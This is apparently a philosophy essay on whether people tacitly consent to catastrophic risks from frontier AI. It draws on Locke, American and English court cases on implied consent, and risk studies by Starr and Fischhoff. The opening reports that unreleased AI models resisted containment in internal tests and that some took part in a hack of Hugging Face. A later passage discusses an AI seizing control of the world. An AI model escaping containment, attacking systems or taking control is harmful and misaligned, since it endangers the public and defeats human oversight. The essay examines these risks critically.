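Some AI models are unreleased, so the public has no product to accept. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills in November 2026 that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow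 its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

If that is right, a model can endanger the woman in the house before its developer has offered her anything. Unreleased models have caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. A defender of step 2 has to explain what benefit the woman accepted from the people running those models.

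The public benefits indirectly from unreleased AI models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also reports a proposal that companies keep their strongest models internal but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A mathematician who builds on the new proof has accepted a benefit, but it would be strange to treat her citing it as permission for Anthropic to risk her life. People who never read the proof have at most received some later benefit from it.

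Treating use as consent would also have perverse results. A company that withheld a dangerous model for safety would have less consent to the model's risks than a company that released the same model to everyone. The cautious company could then gain the missing consent by giving away a game that the model had written.

### A nurse, a farmer and his neighbour

Suppose a nurse's hospital uses software that drafts her notes with a frontier developer's model. The hospital chose the software and she would have to use it even if she hated it, so her use alone is little evidence that she accepts it. But she knows where it comes from and is glad of the hour it saves her each day, so she has probably accepted a benefit in Simmons's sense. The hospital has already paid for the software, and if she owes anything more, it might be to report the mistakes she finds. She hasn't given the developer permission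 to train a more dangerous model, which she doesn't need for her notes.

A farmer in a low-income country uses his phone to call buyers and receive weather forecasts by text message. He may well be offline, as some phone owners in such countries must be. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over there own a mobile phone. He chose the phone and pays for his calls. If a frontier model helped to prepare the forecast, he has benefited from the model without knowing it. He has therefore not accepted anything from its developer, and his payments to the phone company cover what he owes for the service.

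The farmer's neighbour has no phone and lives a day's walk from the nearest clinic, which keeps its records on paper. He still benefits from modern medicine, because vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox in the 1970s and made everyone alive today safer. But he did nothing to obtain that benefit, and it didn't come from AI developers. A developer who claimed that he had accepted AI's risks couldn't point to anything he had done to accept them. Nor could the developer expose the nurse to a risk of global catastrophe without exposing him too.

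## What a person can consent to, and for whom

Even if the woman in the house has tacitly consented to something by staying there and using the electricity, we still need to know how much she has agreed to. According to Step 4, she has the power to accept catastrophic risks in this way. According to the legal route, she accepts whatever dangers her country's law lets people create. Most of what Locke wrote about the limits of consent counts against both claims, but one passage about soldiers helps the argument's defender.

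### A duty to obey and a complaint about danger

Walking to Dover gives the pedlar a duty to obey English law. Klosko, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, illustrates this kind of duty with a driver named Jones. If Jones thinks driving on the left is more efficient but the government requires people to drive on the right, she has to drive on the right. She can keep her opinion, but she has to act on the government's judgement instead. This duty covers how Jones drives but doesn't settle what other drivers may do to her.

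Locke separates these matters in section 11 of the *Second Treatise of Government*. A criminal deserves punishment and also owes compensation to the person he hurt. A magistrate may cancel the punishment if the public good doesn't require it, but he "cannot remit the satisfaction due to any private man", which only the injured person can give up. So if a drunken coachman runs over the pedlar, the king may pardon the coachman, and the pedlar must accept the pardon. But the coachman still owes the pedlar for his broken leg, even though the pedlar submitted to English law by using the road.

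Section 11 is about damage already done, whereas the AI risk may never cause any. A right to compensation would also be worthless after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or collect it. Still, Locke evidently thought that people who submit to a government keep some claims against their neighbours. A defender of the legal route has to explain why the government can cancel a complaint about being endangered but not one about being injured.

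### Power over one's own life

Locke also thought there were limits to what people can consent to. In section 23, he says that nobody can agree to become a slave, because a slave's master may kill him at will, and a man who may not take his own life "cannot give another power over it". In section 135, he applies this to governments. A legislature has only the power that individuals gave up to it. None of them had arbitrary power over anyone's life, including their own, so the legislature can "never have a right to destroy, enslave, or designedly to impoverish the subjects". In section 149, Locke adds that a whole society has no power to surrender its own preservation to somebody else's absolute will. A legislature therefore couldn't give an AI company arbitrary power over people's lives.

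Locke holds that people may not take their own lives because God made them and owns them. In section 6 he says they are "made to last during his, not one another's pleasure". Olsthoorn (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Despotism*, argues that Locke needs this premise to rule out voluntary slavery. On his reading, Locke thinks people own their persons but not their lives. Because the woman owns her person, she is nobody's subject by birth and may put herself under an authority she chooses. But her life belongs to God and she only has the use of it, like a tenant who may take in a lodger but can't permit him to burn down the house. *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Argument for Limited Government* likewise treats the ban on suicide as the indispensable basis of Locke's view that legitimate government has limits.

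Many people today reject the premise. Olsthoorn observes that modern Lockeans who drop the theology have wavered over whether people may sell themselves into slavery. A defender of step 4 can use this to argue that the woman's life is her own, so she may stake it. That is a fair reply about her own life, but her neighbours' lives don't belong to her, even if they don't belong to God either.

The defender could also accept Locke's theology and point out that running a risk of death differs from giving someone the power to kill. A sailor who joins a voyage to the Indies may well drown, but he hasn't made himself the captain's slave. Section 23 forbids people to put themselves under someone who may take their lives "when he pleases", and AI developers don't claim that right. Accepting a deadly risk therefore doesn't always violate the section.

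Section 23 is harder to apply to the danger that worries Häggström, a machine that takes control of the world and pursues its own goals. Such a machine would have the sort of power that Locke thought nobody could grant. In section 137, he says it is much worse to be exposed to one man who commands 100,000 others than to 100,000 separate men. But agreeing to a 1% chance of arbitrary rule isn't obviously the same as agreeing to arbitrary rule, and Locke doesn't discuss chances of this kind.

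Locke's other limit, the rule in section 131 that nobody enters society intending to be worse off, is a way to interpret what people have agreed to, and it doesn't depend on theology. Someone who orders fish in a restaurant hasn't said she wants it cooked, but the waiter should assume she does unless she asks for it raw. Similarly, a person might override Locke's assumption by saying clearly that she accepts a danger for no benefit. But somebody who has consented only tacitly hasn't said anything, so the assumption stands.

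This differs from hypothetical consent, though it may look similar, because the customer really gave an order and the waiter is working out what it includes rather than inventing one.

Developers can reply that they don't intend to make anybody worse off. They expect AI to make most people healthier and richer, and a gamble with good prospects isn't an intention to be worse. That seems right, but Locke also says that each person joins society "the better to preserve himself, his liberty and property". A gamble with everyone's life would be hard to fit into that agreement if its purpose was to make people richer, and much easier if its purpose was to keep them alive.

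### The soldier and the cannon

Locke considers an extreme case of this in section 139. A sergeant may order a soldier to "march up to the mouth of a cannon", where he is almost sure to die, and a general may condemn him to death if he refuses, but neither may take a penny of his money. Locke explains that the army needs blind obedience for "the preservation of the rest", and that taking the soldier's money has nothing to do with that purpose. First Things' *Limited government* calls the illustration "not reassuring" and notes that at least we keep the penny.

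Locke allows a government to send people to their deaths but forbids arbitrary power, meaning power that its holder may use for any purpose he likes. The sergeant's power is absolute, because the soldier may not dispute the order, but it isn't arbitrary, because the sergeant has it only to preserve the army and the commonwealth. Locke takes a similar view of property in section 159, where he says the law should give way if somebody has to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

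A government could use these passages to defend an AI race. Suppose a hostile country is close to building AI that would let it conquer its neighbours, and a threatened government urges its own companies to build faster, although it knows they might lose control of what they build. It could tell its citizens that they are in the soldier's position. It would admit that the danger is real, but argue that their country's survival requires it and that they accepted the government's right to make such decisions when they accepted its authority. This is probably the best case for the legal route using Locke's own principles.

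However, the soldier dies so that others may live, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill the others too. The government can reply that it is accepting only a chance of catastrophe, to avoid something worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance, without the race, of a conquest that would kill a tenth of its citizens. The race would remove that danger but create a 2% chance that everyone dies. On average, the government would lose 1% of its citizens without the race and 2% with it, so it shouldn't race. But if the chance of conquest were 30%, it would lose 3% without the race and still 2% with it, so the race would save lives among its own people.

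The calculation leaves out everyone in other countries, who would bear the 2% risk without being in any danger of conquest. In section 135, Locke says that the fundamental law of nature is the preservation of mankind, not of one commonwealth, and that "no human sanction can be good, or valid against it".

The race must also be necessary. In Locke's example, the house next door is already burning. If two governments race only because each fears the other, they are more like neighbours who each fill their cellars with gunpowder for fear of the other's. Either government could try proposing that both stop.

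Even a necessary race would not justify everything that AI companies do. A sergeant who sent a man to the cannon's mouth to win a bet would be abusing his rank. Likewise, a company that trains a riskier model to win customers can't rely on a power that exists for defence, although in practice one model may serve both purposes. Locke's example also concerns a man under military discipline, and he never says that an English sergeant could give the same order to the Danish pedlar just because the pedlar was using the road.

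Locke says in section 168 that people keep the right to decide for themselves whether their rulers are using power against them, and that "this judgment they cannot part with". So the government would not have the final say on whether the danger was necessary. Section 139 might justify a government in running a deadly risk during an emergency, but citizens who thought the emergency was invented would still have a complaint against it.

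### From the majority to the law

Outside an emergency, a defender of the legal route has to rely on ordinary politics. By joining a political community, the woman agrees to let the majority decide. The majority, through its representatives, either passes a law about AI or leaves developers free. Either way, on this view, she has accepted the risk.

The first difficulty is that the woman may never have joined the body politic. Locke says in section 97 of the *Second Treatise of Government* that a person must accept majority decisions because he has consented "with others to make one body politic", but tacit consent doesn't make anyone a member. If she has consented only tacitly, she has to obey the majority's laws, but it doesn't follow that its decisions count as her own.

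The defender's best text is section 140, where Locke says that taxes require a person's own consent, which he defines as "the consent of the majority". If a vote in Parliament can count as the woman's consent to losing part of her income, perhaps it can also count as her consent to a risk. And if Davis is right that people expressly consent by seeking to vote, she may be a full member after all. But according to section 99, even members give the majority only the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite into society". Taxes meet this condition because they pay for everyone's protection. A majority that wanted to accept a catastrophic risk on the woman's behalf would have to show that accepting it also protects people.

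Suppose that it can. We then need to ask what the law does when it leaves developers free to build their models. It might simply permit the work, in the sense of not forbidding it. The law also permits a man to break his promise to drive a friend to hospital, but he still wrongs his friend if he does. Or the law might authorise the work, as a licence gives the owners of the chemical works a legal right to operate. For the legal route to succeed, the law must also make it true that developers don't wrong the people they endanger.

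Laws sometimes do this, as with speed limits. But drivers and pedestrians need a shared rule, and several different limits would be reasonable. Most people also travel by car at some times and on foot at others, so they impose risks on one another and benefit in similar ways. With frontier AI, a few companies impose a risk on billions of people who could never impose a comparable one in return. People can also get along without agreeing on a level of AI risk, whereas drivers need to agree on a speed.

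Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, compares authorising someone to use power with consenting to what they do. Both can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible, but authorisation also lets the authorised person give others reasons to do as she says. Lazar argues that both should be informed and public, and that people must be able to withdraw them. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of the result. The next morning, none of them can show that they have authority over litter, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

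A legislature that has never debated frontier AI has done even less than this town, which did intend to appoint someone. Withdrawing permission is also harder with AI. The town can dismiss a bad constable, and a legislature can refuse to license the next model, but if people lost control of an existing model, repealing its licence wouldn't restore it.

In his paper, Lazar accepts that when somebody uses power without proper authority but for sufficiently good reasons, the person directly affected often has no valid complaint, although the political community does. A developer might therefore argue that the benefits of AI are great enough to remove the woman's personal complaint. But if so, they would remove it whether or not she had consented to anything.

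Where no law covers AI, a developer can cite section 22, in which Locke says that people under government are free to follow their own will "where the rule prescribes not". But Locke thinks natural law still applies in society, and in section 6 he says it forbids anyone to impair another person's life or even "what tends to the preservation of the life". Without a law on AI, then, developers are roughly where they would be in a state of nature, free to do as they please as long as they don't endanger other people.

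Locke does treat silence as a kind of permission in one place. In section 164, he says that people allow prerogative, the ruler's power to act for the public good without a law, by acquiescing in its use. But they allow it to their rulers, not to private companies, and only while it serves the people.

Locke's theory may even limit how far a legislature can leave the matter to companies. Locke says in section 141 that the people gave the legislature power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". A legislature that lets a company decide how much danger the whole population will bear comes close to making that company a legislator. The defender can fairly answer that a company doesn't command anybody by training a model. But people can sometimes avoid a command by leaving the country, and they can't avoid this danger that way.

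### How much a silent agreement contains

Klosko raises a problem for every version of the argument, which is that tacit consent often leaves it unclear what a person has agreed to do. If Grey promises to pay Green $10, by contrast, the promise specifies what Grey owes. Even voting is ambiguous. The political theorist John Plamenatz thought that people who take part in a free election consent to the authority of whoever wins, but Klosko points out that a voter may only have wanted to keep out a worse candidate.

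This lets the authorities supply the terms themselves. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens claim that by staying, Socrates has agreed to do whatever the city instructs. Klosko thinks the language suggests an obligation with almost no limits. A developer who says that residents have accepted the risks of AI is also supplying the terms, on a smaller scale, since the residents said nothing about AI.

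Klosko takes this as a reason to base political obligation on fairness instead. Someone who wanted to keep tacit consent could limit it to what the purpose of the arrangement requires, roughly as Locke does in sections 131 and 135. Under that limit, a person who uses a road agrees to what makes the road safe and usable. American courts have had to decide how much that includes.

### Consenting by driving

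Every American state has an implied-consent law, which treats people who drive on public roads as having agreed to a test for alcohol if the police arrest them for drunk driving. New York passed the first in 1953. Drivers who refuse the test usually lose their licences, and prosecutors may use the refusal as evidence against them. But more than a fifth of drivers asked to take the test in 2011 refused, partly because the penalties for driving very drunk could be worse than those for refusing. Some states therefore made refusal a crime.

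Three drivers challenged such laws in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016). Danny Birchfield had driven off a North Dakota highway into a ditch, and he refused a blood test. William Bernard refused a breath test after the police in Minnesota arrested him near a boat launch, where witnesses said he had been driving a truck in his underwear. Steve Beylund let a nurse take his blood, but only after an officer had told him that refusing was a crime. The Court treated the penalties for refusing differently:

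| Penalty for refusing | What happened to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a licence, or having the refusal used as evidence | Left standing | The drivers didn't challenge it, and the Court had approved of such laws before |
| Criminal punishment for refusing a breath test | Stood | The police may require a breath test from anyone they lawfully arrest for drunk driving |
| Criminal punishment for refusing a blood test | Fell | A blood test is much more intrusive, and driving doesn't count as agreeing to one under threat of prosecution |

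So the Court overturned Birchfield's conviction but held that Bernard had no right to refuse. It sent Beylund's case back to North Dakota for a new decision on whether he had really consented, since the officer's warning had been partly wrong.

When the Court rejected the punishment for refusing a blood test, it said there must be "a limit to the consequences" that the law can treat people as having accepted just by choosing to drive on public roads. The federal government had suggested that motorists could consent only to reasonable conditions that are connected to driving and carry penalties proportionate to the offence. The Court thought this was much the same as its own standard, and concluded that threatening to prosecute people for refusing a blood test didn't meet it.

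In Bernard's case, the Court upheld the breath test under a rule about searching people after an arrest, not on the basis of consent. Denning, in *Breath Tests Incident to Arrest are Reasonable*, complains that the Court never gave a coherent theory of implied consent. If it is unreasonable to make a driver take a blood test without a warrant, it is unclear why a state may take away her licence for refusing one.

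Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of Gerald Mitchell, who was so drunk that he passed out on the way to a hospital in Wisconsin. An officer read him the standard statement offering him a chance to refuse a blood test, heard no reply, and had the hospital take his blood. Wisconsin argued that Mitchell had consented by driving on its highways, and under its law an unconscious person is presumed not to have withdrawn that consent. Mitchell's lawyer warned that a state could as easily declare that driving is consent to a tracking device on the car.

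In *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the police may almost always test an unconscious driver without a warrant because of the emergency, not because the driver has consented. According to the leading opinion, the Court's earlier decisions never relied on the idea that implied-consent laws "create actual consent". Three dissenting justices went further, arguing that Wisconsin's statute could not create the actual and informed consent that the Constitution requires, according to Oyez, a website about the Court's cases. Talley (2022), in *The Fourth Amendment and the Dangerous Fiction of "Implied Consent"*, agrees with the dissenters and calls consent a historical fact about what someone did on a particular occasion, which a legislature can't create by declaring that it exists. Talley also notes that the Court hasn't decided whether implied-consent statutes are valid.

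These cases are only an analogy, since they concern when American police may search someone without a warrant, not when one private party wrongs another by endangering her. But the drivers' situation was much more favourable to tacit consent than the woman's. A statute set out in advance what people would be taken to accept by driving, the police explained the consequences of refusing before they took any blood, and alcohol testing is plainly related to driving. Even so, Birchfield hadn't agreed to a blood test on pain of conviction. It is hard to believe that by driving to work the woman has agreed to a risk of death from a machine that has nothing to do with the road, when no statute says so.

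The state won where it could show that it needed the test and that the intrusion was slight enough, or that there was an emergency. A government justifying the risks of AI would probably do better to argue likewise that the work is necessary than to tell people they have already agreed to it.

### Consenting on behalf of others

Even if the woman could accept the risk and did, she would have accepted it only for herself. Locke's claim that a father can't bind his son is one case of a wider rule that nobody can consent away what belongs to another person. In section 116 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that the father can no more give away the son's liberty than that "of any body else".

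Parents accept some risks for young children. A mother may agree to a heart operation that could kill her daughter. Locke says in section 118 that a child is under his father's authority until the age of discretion, but in section 170 that parents have this power for the children's own good. The operation meets that condition because its purpose is to save the daughter. A mother who entered her daughter in a dangerous experiment to benefit strangers would be misusing her authority.

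A defender could say that AI is more like the operation, because it might cure diseases that the daughter will get one day. Perhaps a mother who honestly believes this may accept the risk on her daughter's behalf. But another mother may believe the opposite, and she has the same authority over her own son. Neither can decide for the other's child. The first mother's acceptance also stops applying to her daughter when the daughter turns eighteen, even though the risk may continue.

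People who aren't born yet are even harder to include. The closest thing in Locke is the condition that a father may attach to the land he leaves his son, but the son can turn the land down. Someone born in 2060 into a world controlled by powerful machines won't have been offered anything he could turn down. If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no later generations to complain, and philosophers disagree about whether we can wrong people by preventing them from existing. But if some people survived, any descendants would have to live with the results of a gamble they never accepted.

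One country cannot accept the risk for another either. Locke says in section 95 of the *Second Treatise of Government* that any number of people may form a political community "because it injures not the freedom of the rest", who are left as they were. His defence of majority rule therefore assumes that outsiders lose nothing. In section 9, he says that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are to an American Indian merely "men without authority". If every adult in the United States voted to accept the risks of frontier AI, they would make up less than 5% of the people exposed to those risks, and the woman in Nairobi would still not have consented.

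In a treaty among all the world's governments, each government could agree only to what its people had given it the power to accept. If Locke is right in sections 131 and 135, that power doesn't include gambling with their lives for wealth.

One person's consent doesn't remove anyone else's complaint, just as it wouldn't have removed the relatives' complaints in Häggström's taxi, and the same is true if almost everyone consents. Suppose that 99% of the world's population read all the evidence and signed a statement accepting the risk. The signers would give up their own complaints, but about 80 million people would not have signed, and a developer can't build a model that could cause a global catastrophe but endangers only the signers. Signing might even be wrong by Locke's standards, because it encourages a gamble with 80 million unwilling people. Locke says in section 6 that anyone whose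 own preservation isn't at stake ought to preserve the rest of mankind "as much as he can".

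## Whether living with ordinary risks shows acceptance of catastrophic ones

On the direct route, the woman herself accepts the AI risk from the people who create it, so nobody has to accept it for her. A defender can argue for this by starting with risks unrelated to AI. The woman drives to work, lives downstream of a dam, and uses electricity from power stations that sometimes kill people. She knows all this and carries on. So, the defender says, she has accepted the risks of technical progress, and frontier AI is only the latest of them.

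This is an argument for step 3, that the terms of a technological society include the risks of AI. It would be stronger if we knew how much danger people had accepted from older technologies. In 1969 an engineer tried to measure it.

### Starr's measurements

Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to help governments decide how safe a new technology had to be. In an article in *Science*, he suggested that society had already found by trial and error an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its older technologies, and that anyone could find that balance in the statistics. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions behind this method. One is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns, and the other is that the preferences they reveal last long enough to predict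 what people will accept next.

Starr measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure, which let him compare a dangerous sport that takes an afternoon with a power supply that runs all day. For example, if 100 million people each spend an hour a day in cars and 40,000 of them die in crashes in a year, the risk is 40,000 deaths over 36.5 billion hours, or about 1.1 deaths per million hours.

He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For activities that people choose, such as hunting and skiing, he used what the average participant spent. For those that society more or less imposes, he estimated what the activity added to people's income. He considered how far output might fall without electricity, and valued it at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of American output per person at the time.

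Starr plotted risk against benefit and concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Miners' wages seemed to follow the same rule. He suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which was around one in a million per hour.

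Even if Starr was right, his first conclusion counts against AI developers. The woman in the house didn't choose the risk from frontier AI, so she would tolerate only a thousandth of the risk that a skier tolerates for the same benefit. The cubic relation is more favorable to developers. If it holds, a company that wants to impose 1,000 times the risk of some accepted technology needs to offer only ten times the benefit.

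But Otway and Cohen couldn't reproduce the cubic relation from Starr's own data. For voluntary activities, they found that the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8 power of the benefit. Starr's curve for involuntary activities had only four points, for motor vehicles, airliners, electricity and natural hazards. He had no figure for the benefit of natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. They also argued that most of a miner's wage pays for his work, not for the danger. After they subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the rest of the wage rose roughly in proportion to the risk.

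These differences would matter a great deal to the developer. With a sixth-power relation, a little over three times the benefit would justify 1,000 times the risk, whereas simple proportion would require 1,000 times the benefit. Otway and Cohen doubted that any simple formula of this kind existed, and considered any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks speculative. They added that Starr had been more careful about his results than many who cited them.

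### What people say about the risks they live with

Starr inferred what risks people accept without asking them. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations, swimming, motor vehicles and nuclear power. The participants also said whether the present risk of each was acceptable and, if not, how much safer it would have to become. The researchers were asking for the point beyond which more safety would not be worth the sacrifices it required, rather than for perfect safety.

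The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, and they saw little systematic relationship between the current risks and benefits of activities. But they said they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities. So Starr may have been right that people are willing to trade risk for benefit. If these answers are typical, though, he was wrong to think that society had already reached the balance people wanted.

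Seventy-six members of one organisation may not be typical, and people can say that cars should be safer without giving anything up. A defender of Starr's method can reply that we learn more from what people do than from what they say. Yet a person can usually act on only a few of her opinions about risk. She can decide whether to buy a car and how fast to drive it, but she can't buy a safer road network.

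People also distinguish between technologies that do the same job. *Rating the Risks*, which covers the same thirty items, reports how League members, students, members of a local club and a group of experts described each one. All four groups saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic. They described other electric power as more voluntary, more familiar and less catastrophic. Their contentment with ordinary power stations therefore does not show that they accepted nuclear ones, let alone technologies not yet invented.

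Some of them probably overestimated the danger. More than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, whereas an official study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. But people who refuse something out of exaggerated fear have still refused it. They might have accepted nuclear power if they had been better informed, but that is hypothetical consent again.

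### Putting up with a danger

Two neighbours might live below the dam, one who campaigned for it because she wanted the electricity and another who spent ten years trying to stop it. They would spend the same number of hours in its path, and both would drown if it burst. Starr's method would treat the present risk as acceptable to both, since it uses only deaths, hours and dollars. Those figures could be the same in a country where everybody thought the dam was safe enough and in one where half the people hated it and couldn't afford to move.

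The method therefore does not distinguish tolerating a risk from accepting it. Starr noticed that car travel had spread to nearly everyone while its risk fell to about that of disease, and he thought this probably represented "a true societal judgement". Otway and Cohen point out that disposable income grew about fourfold while participation grew about sevenfold. Perhaps many people had always been willing to run the risk and could at last afford a car.

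An average can also hide a conflict between the people it covers. Asveld (2008), in *Respect for Autonomy and Technological Risks*, considers sports utility vehicles, which make their drivers feel safe but double the chance that a pedestrian will die if one hits her. Asveld says the drivers obviously consent to the risks and some of the people around them obviously don't. If we divide all the deaths by all the hours, we get one number for both groups.

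A defender could fairly say that people complain about the risks they really mind, and that hardly anyone campaigns to abolish cars. But in most democracies, people have argued about cars for more than a century, and their representatives have voted on speed limits, driving tests, seat belts and drink-driving. If the public has in some sense accepted the danger of the roads, those decisions are better evidence of it than the fact that people drive. Frontier AI does not yet have a comparable history of public debate and legislation.

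The woman may also have a simpler reason not to complain about careful drivers, which is that they don't wrong her. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that each of us has a right that others not expose us to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. If careful drivers have sufficient reasons, they respect this right whether or not she has agreed to anything. Her silence about them would then be no evidence that she consents to other dangers.

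### The stone and the hatchet

Courts have had to decide whether people who stay near a known danger have agreed to it, most often when a worker has sued his employer. In one case, a man called Smith held a drill while two others took turns hitting it with a hammer. Nearby, another crew's steam crane swung stones over his head. According to E-Law Resources' *Smith v Baker & Sons*, he knew this was dangerous and complained about it, but kept working until a stone fell and injured him.

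His employers relied on an old legal maxim that a willing person suffers no wrong. The Court of Appeal agreed, but in 1891 the House of Lords did not. As Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons* explains, the Lords held that continuing to work in full knowledge of the danger did not by itself prevent Smith from recovering damages. Whether he had assented was a question of fact, and there was no evidence that he had assented to this particular risk. A passage from the textbook *Salmond on Torts*, which the legal research service Alexi reproduces, says that for the maxim to apply, the worker must have "agreed to run the risk" in the sense of releasing his employer from the duty not to create it. His knowledge may be evidence of such an agreement but "nothing more".

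Nine years later, a Massachusetts court decided a similar case the other way. Lamson had painted hatchets for the American Axe & Tool Company for many years. About a year before his accident, the company installed new drying racks, and vibration from nearby machinery made the hatchets likely to fall off them. Lamson complained, and the superintendent told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, and a hatchet later fell on him. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*, Holmes (1900) ruled against him. LexPlug's *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*, a summary for law students, describes the rule as applying to a worker who understands a specific and permanent danger, complains, is told to accept it or leave, and chooses to stay.

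Smith and Lamson both knew about the danger, complained and kept working. But Lamson had received an ultimatum, which put him in something close to Simmons's clear choice situation. He knew what the company would take his staying to mean and how he could refuse. The English decision in Smith's case still seems to me the better moral model, because a man with rent to pay may stay despite a danger without agreeing to it. Holmes's decision is at least understandable, since Lamson could have escaped the hatchets by leaving his job.

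The case that the woman in the house consented is weaker than the case for either man. She knows something about the danger, as Smith did, but nobody has told her to accept it or leave, and she has nowhere safer to go. Lamson also had a year to watch the racks shake and form his own view of them, whereas each new AI model may bring dangers that the last one didn't have. The closest parallel to Lamson would be an engineer at an AI company whose manager has told her to accept the risks of its research or resign, but even she would be no safer after resigning.

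### Gains in advance

Perhaps people consent to a risk by profiting from it, even if they don't consent just by carrying on with their lives. In 1980 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that people who gain in advance from a rule have consented to the losses it later brings them. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and doesn't win can't complain that she never agreed to lose her money. Posner thought much of the law works similarly. Suppose drivers have to pay for accidents only if they were careless, and this rule makes insurance cheaper for everybody than a rule under which they always pay. A woman injured by a careful driver will have to bear her own loss. But in Posner's view she has consented to it, because years of lower premiums have compensated her in advance.

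A defender of step 3 could adapt this argument by saying that everyone gains from living in a society that lets people invent things freely, so the victims of an invention that turns out badly have already been compensated. The argument would apply even if they had never thought about AI, just as the driver needn't have thought about the law of accidents.

In the same year, Ronald Dworkin replied to Posner that a person's interests are distinct from her consent. If a rule was in the driver's interest, she had a reason to agree to it, but it doesn't follow that she did. The lottery player bought a ticket, but the driver did nothing comparable. Suppose a stranger takes $10 from my wallet and bets it on a horse at excellent odds. It may have been a better bet than any I would have made, but if the horse loses, he can't tell me that I consented. Posner allowed that the consent he had in mind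 was implied or, more accurately, hypothetical, so Enoch's objections to hypothetical consent also apply to it.

The argument also works only if people gained. A man who has never owned a car gets nothing from cheaper motor insurance, though a careful driver may still run him over. Likewise, the farmer's neighbour with no phone has gained little or nothing from AI developers. Many of the benefits developers promise lie in the future, and a cure that arrives in 2040 can't be advance compensation for someone a catastrophe kills in 2030.

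### A year on the road and a 2% risk

Some people have said how much AI risk they would accept. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. Häggström reports that Aaronson thinks humanity faces many threats even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but he says his own would be well below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

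Aaronson's figure of 2% is much higher than the yearly risk of dying on American roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that about 39,000 people died in traffic in 2024, when the population was about 340 million. The average American therefore had about a 1 in 8,700 chance of dying on the road that year, and Aaronson's figure is about 170 times as high. This comparison is rather unfair to Aaronson, though, because he meant his figure to cover AI development as a whole, not a single year. Over eighty years at the same rate, the risk from traffic adds up to about 0.9%.

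| Risk | Chance of death for one American | Americans who die |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic for one year | 1 in 8,700 | About 39,000 |
| Road traffic for eighty years | 0.9% | About 3 million, a few at a time |
| One 2% risk of extinction | 2% | Either none or all 340 million |
| Thirty-five separate 2% risks | 51% | Either none or all 340 million |

For one person, a 2% risk is about twice her lifetime risk of dying on the road. That is high but not unheard of, since people who try to climb Everest run a risk of roughly 1% for a much smaller reward. If we looked only at her own chance of dying, it wouldn't be absurd to suggest that someone who drives every day might accept Aaronson's gamble. But Aaronson, like a climber, was speaking only for himself, and he offers no evidence that anyone else has accepted the same figure.

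Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every other company's releases. The chance of surviving 35 such risks is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so a catastrophe would be slightly more likely than not.

This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the danger depends mainly on one question, such as whether a safety method that all the companies use works, then surviving the first few releases is some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total will be lower than 51%. But later models are more capable, so the risk from each could grow. Whatever the total, agreeing to one risk isn't agreeing to a long series of them, just as a patient who accepts an operation with a 2% death rate hasn't agreed to have 35 operations.

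### Everyone at once

Suppose the American government could get rid of all ordinary road deaths in exchange for a 1 in 8,700 chance each year of a single accident that killed every American. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths would stay the same. A strictly selfish person might not care which system she lived under, but most people would be horrified by the exchange.

When a woman drives to work, she risks her own life and a few others, but she can expect that if she dies, her friends will look after her children, the children will grow up, and engineers may improve the junction where she crashed. These expectations help make the risk tolerable. They disappear if everybody dies together, so her willingness to drive doesn't show that she would accept the same personal risk as part of a gamble with everyone's life. The people in *Rating the Risks* seem to have cared about this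 too. They thought nuclear power was riskier than the few deaths it caused in an ordinary year would suggest, and the possibility of a disaster explained much or all of the difference.

A road accident also leaves people who can pay compensation and people who can receive it. If a careless driver kills the woman, his insurer can compensate her family. The New York court that refused to make the mill owner pay for the damage from his exploding boiler could at least say that his neighbour would continue to share in the general good. Extinction would leave nobody to share in that good, so any compensation would have to be paid beforehand.

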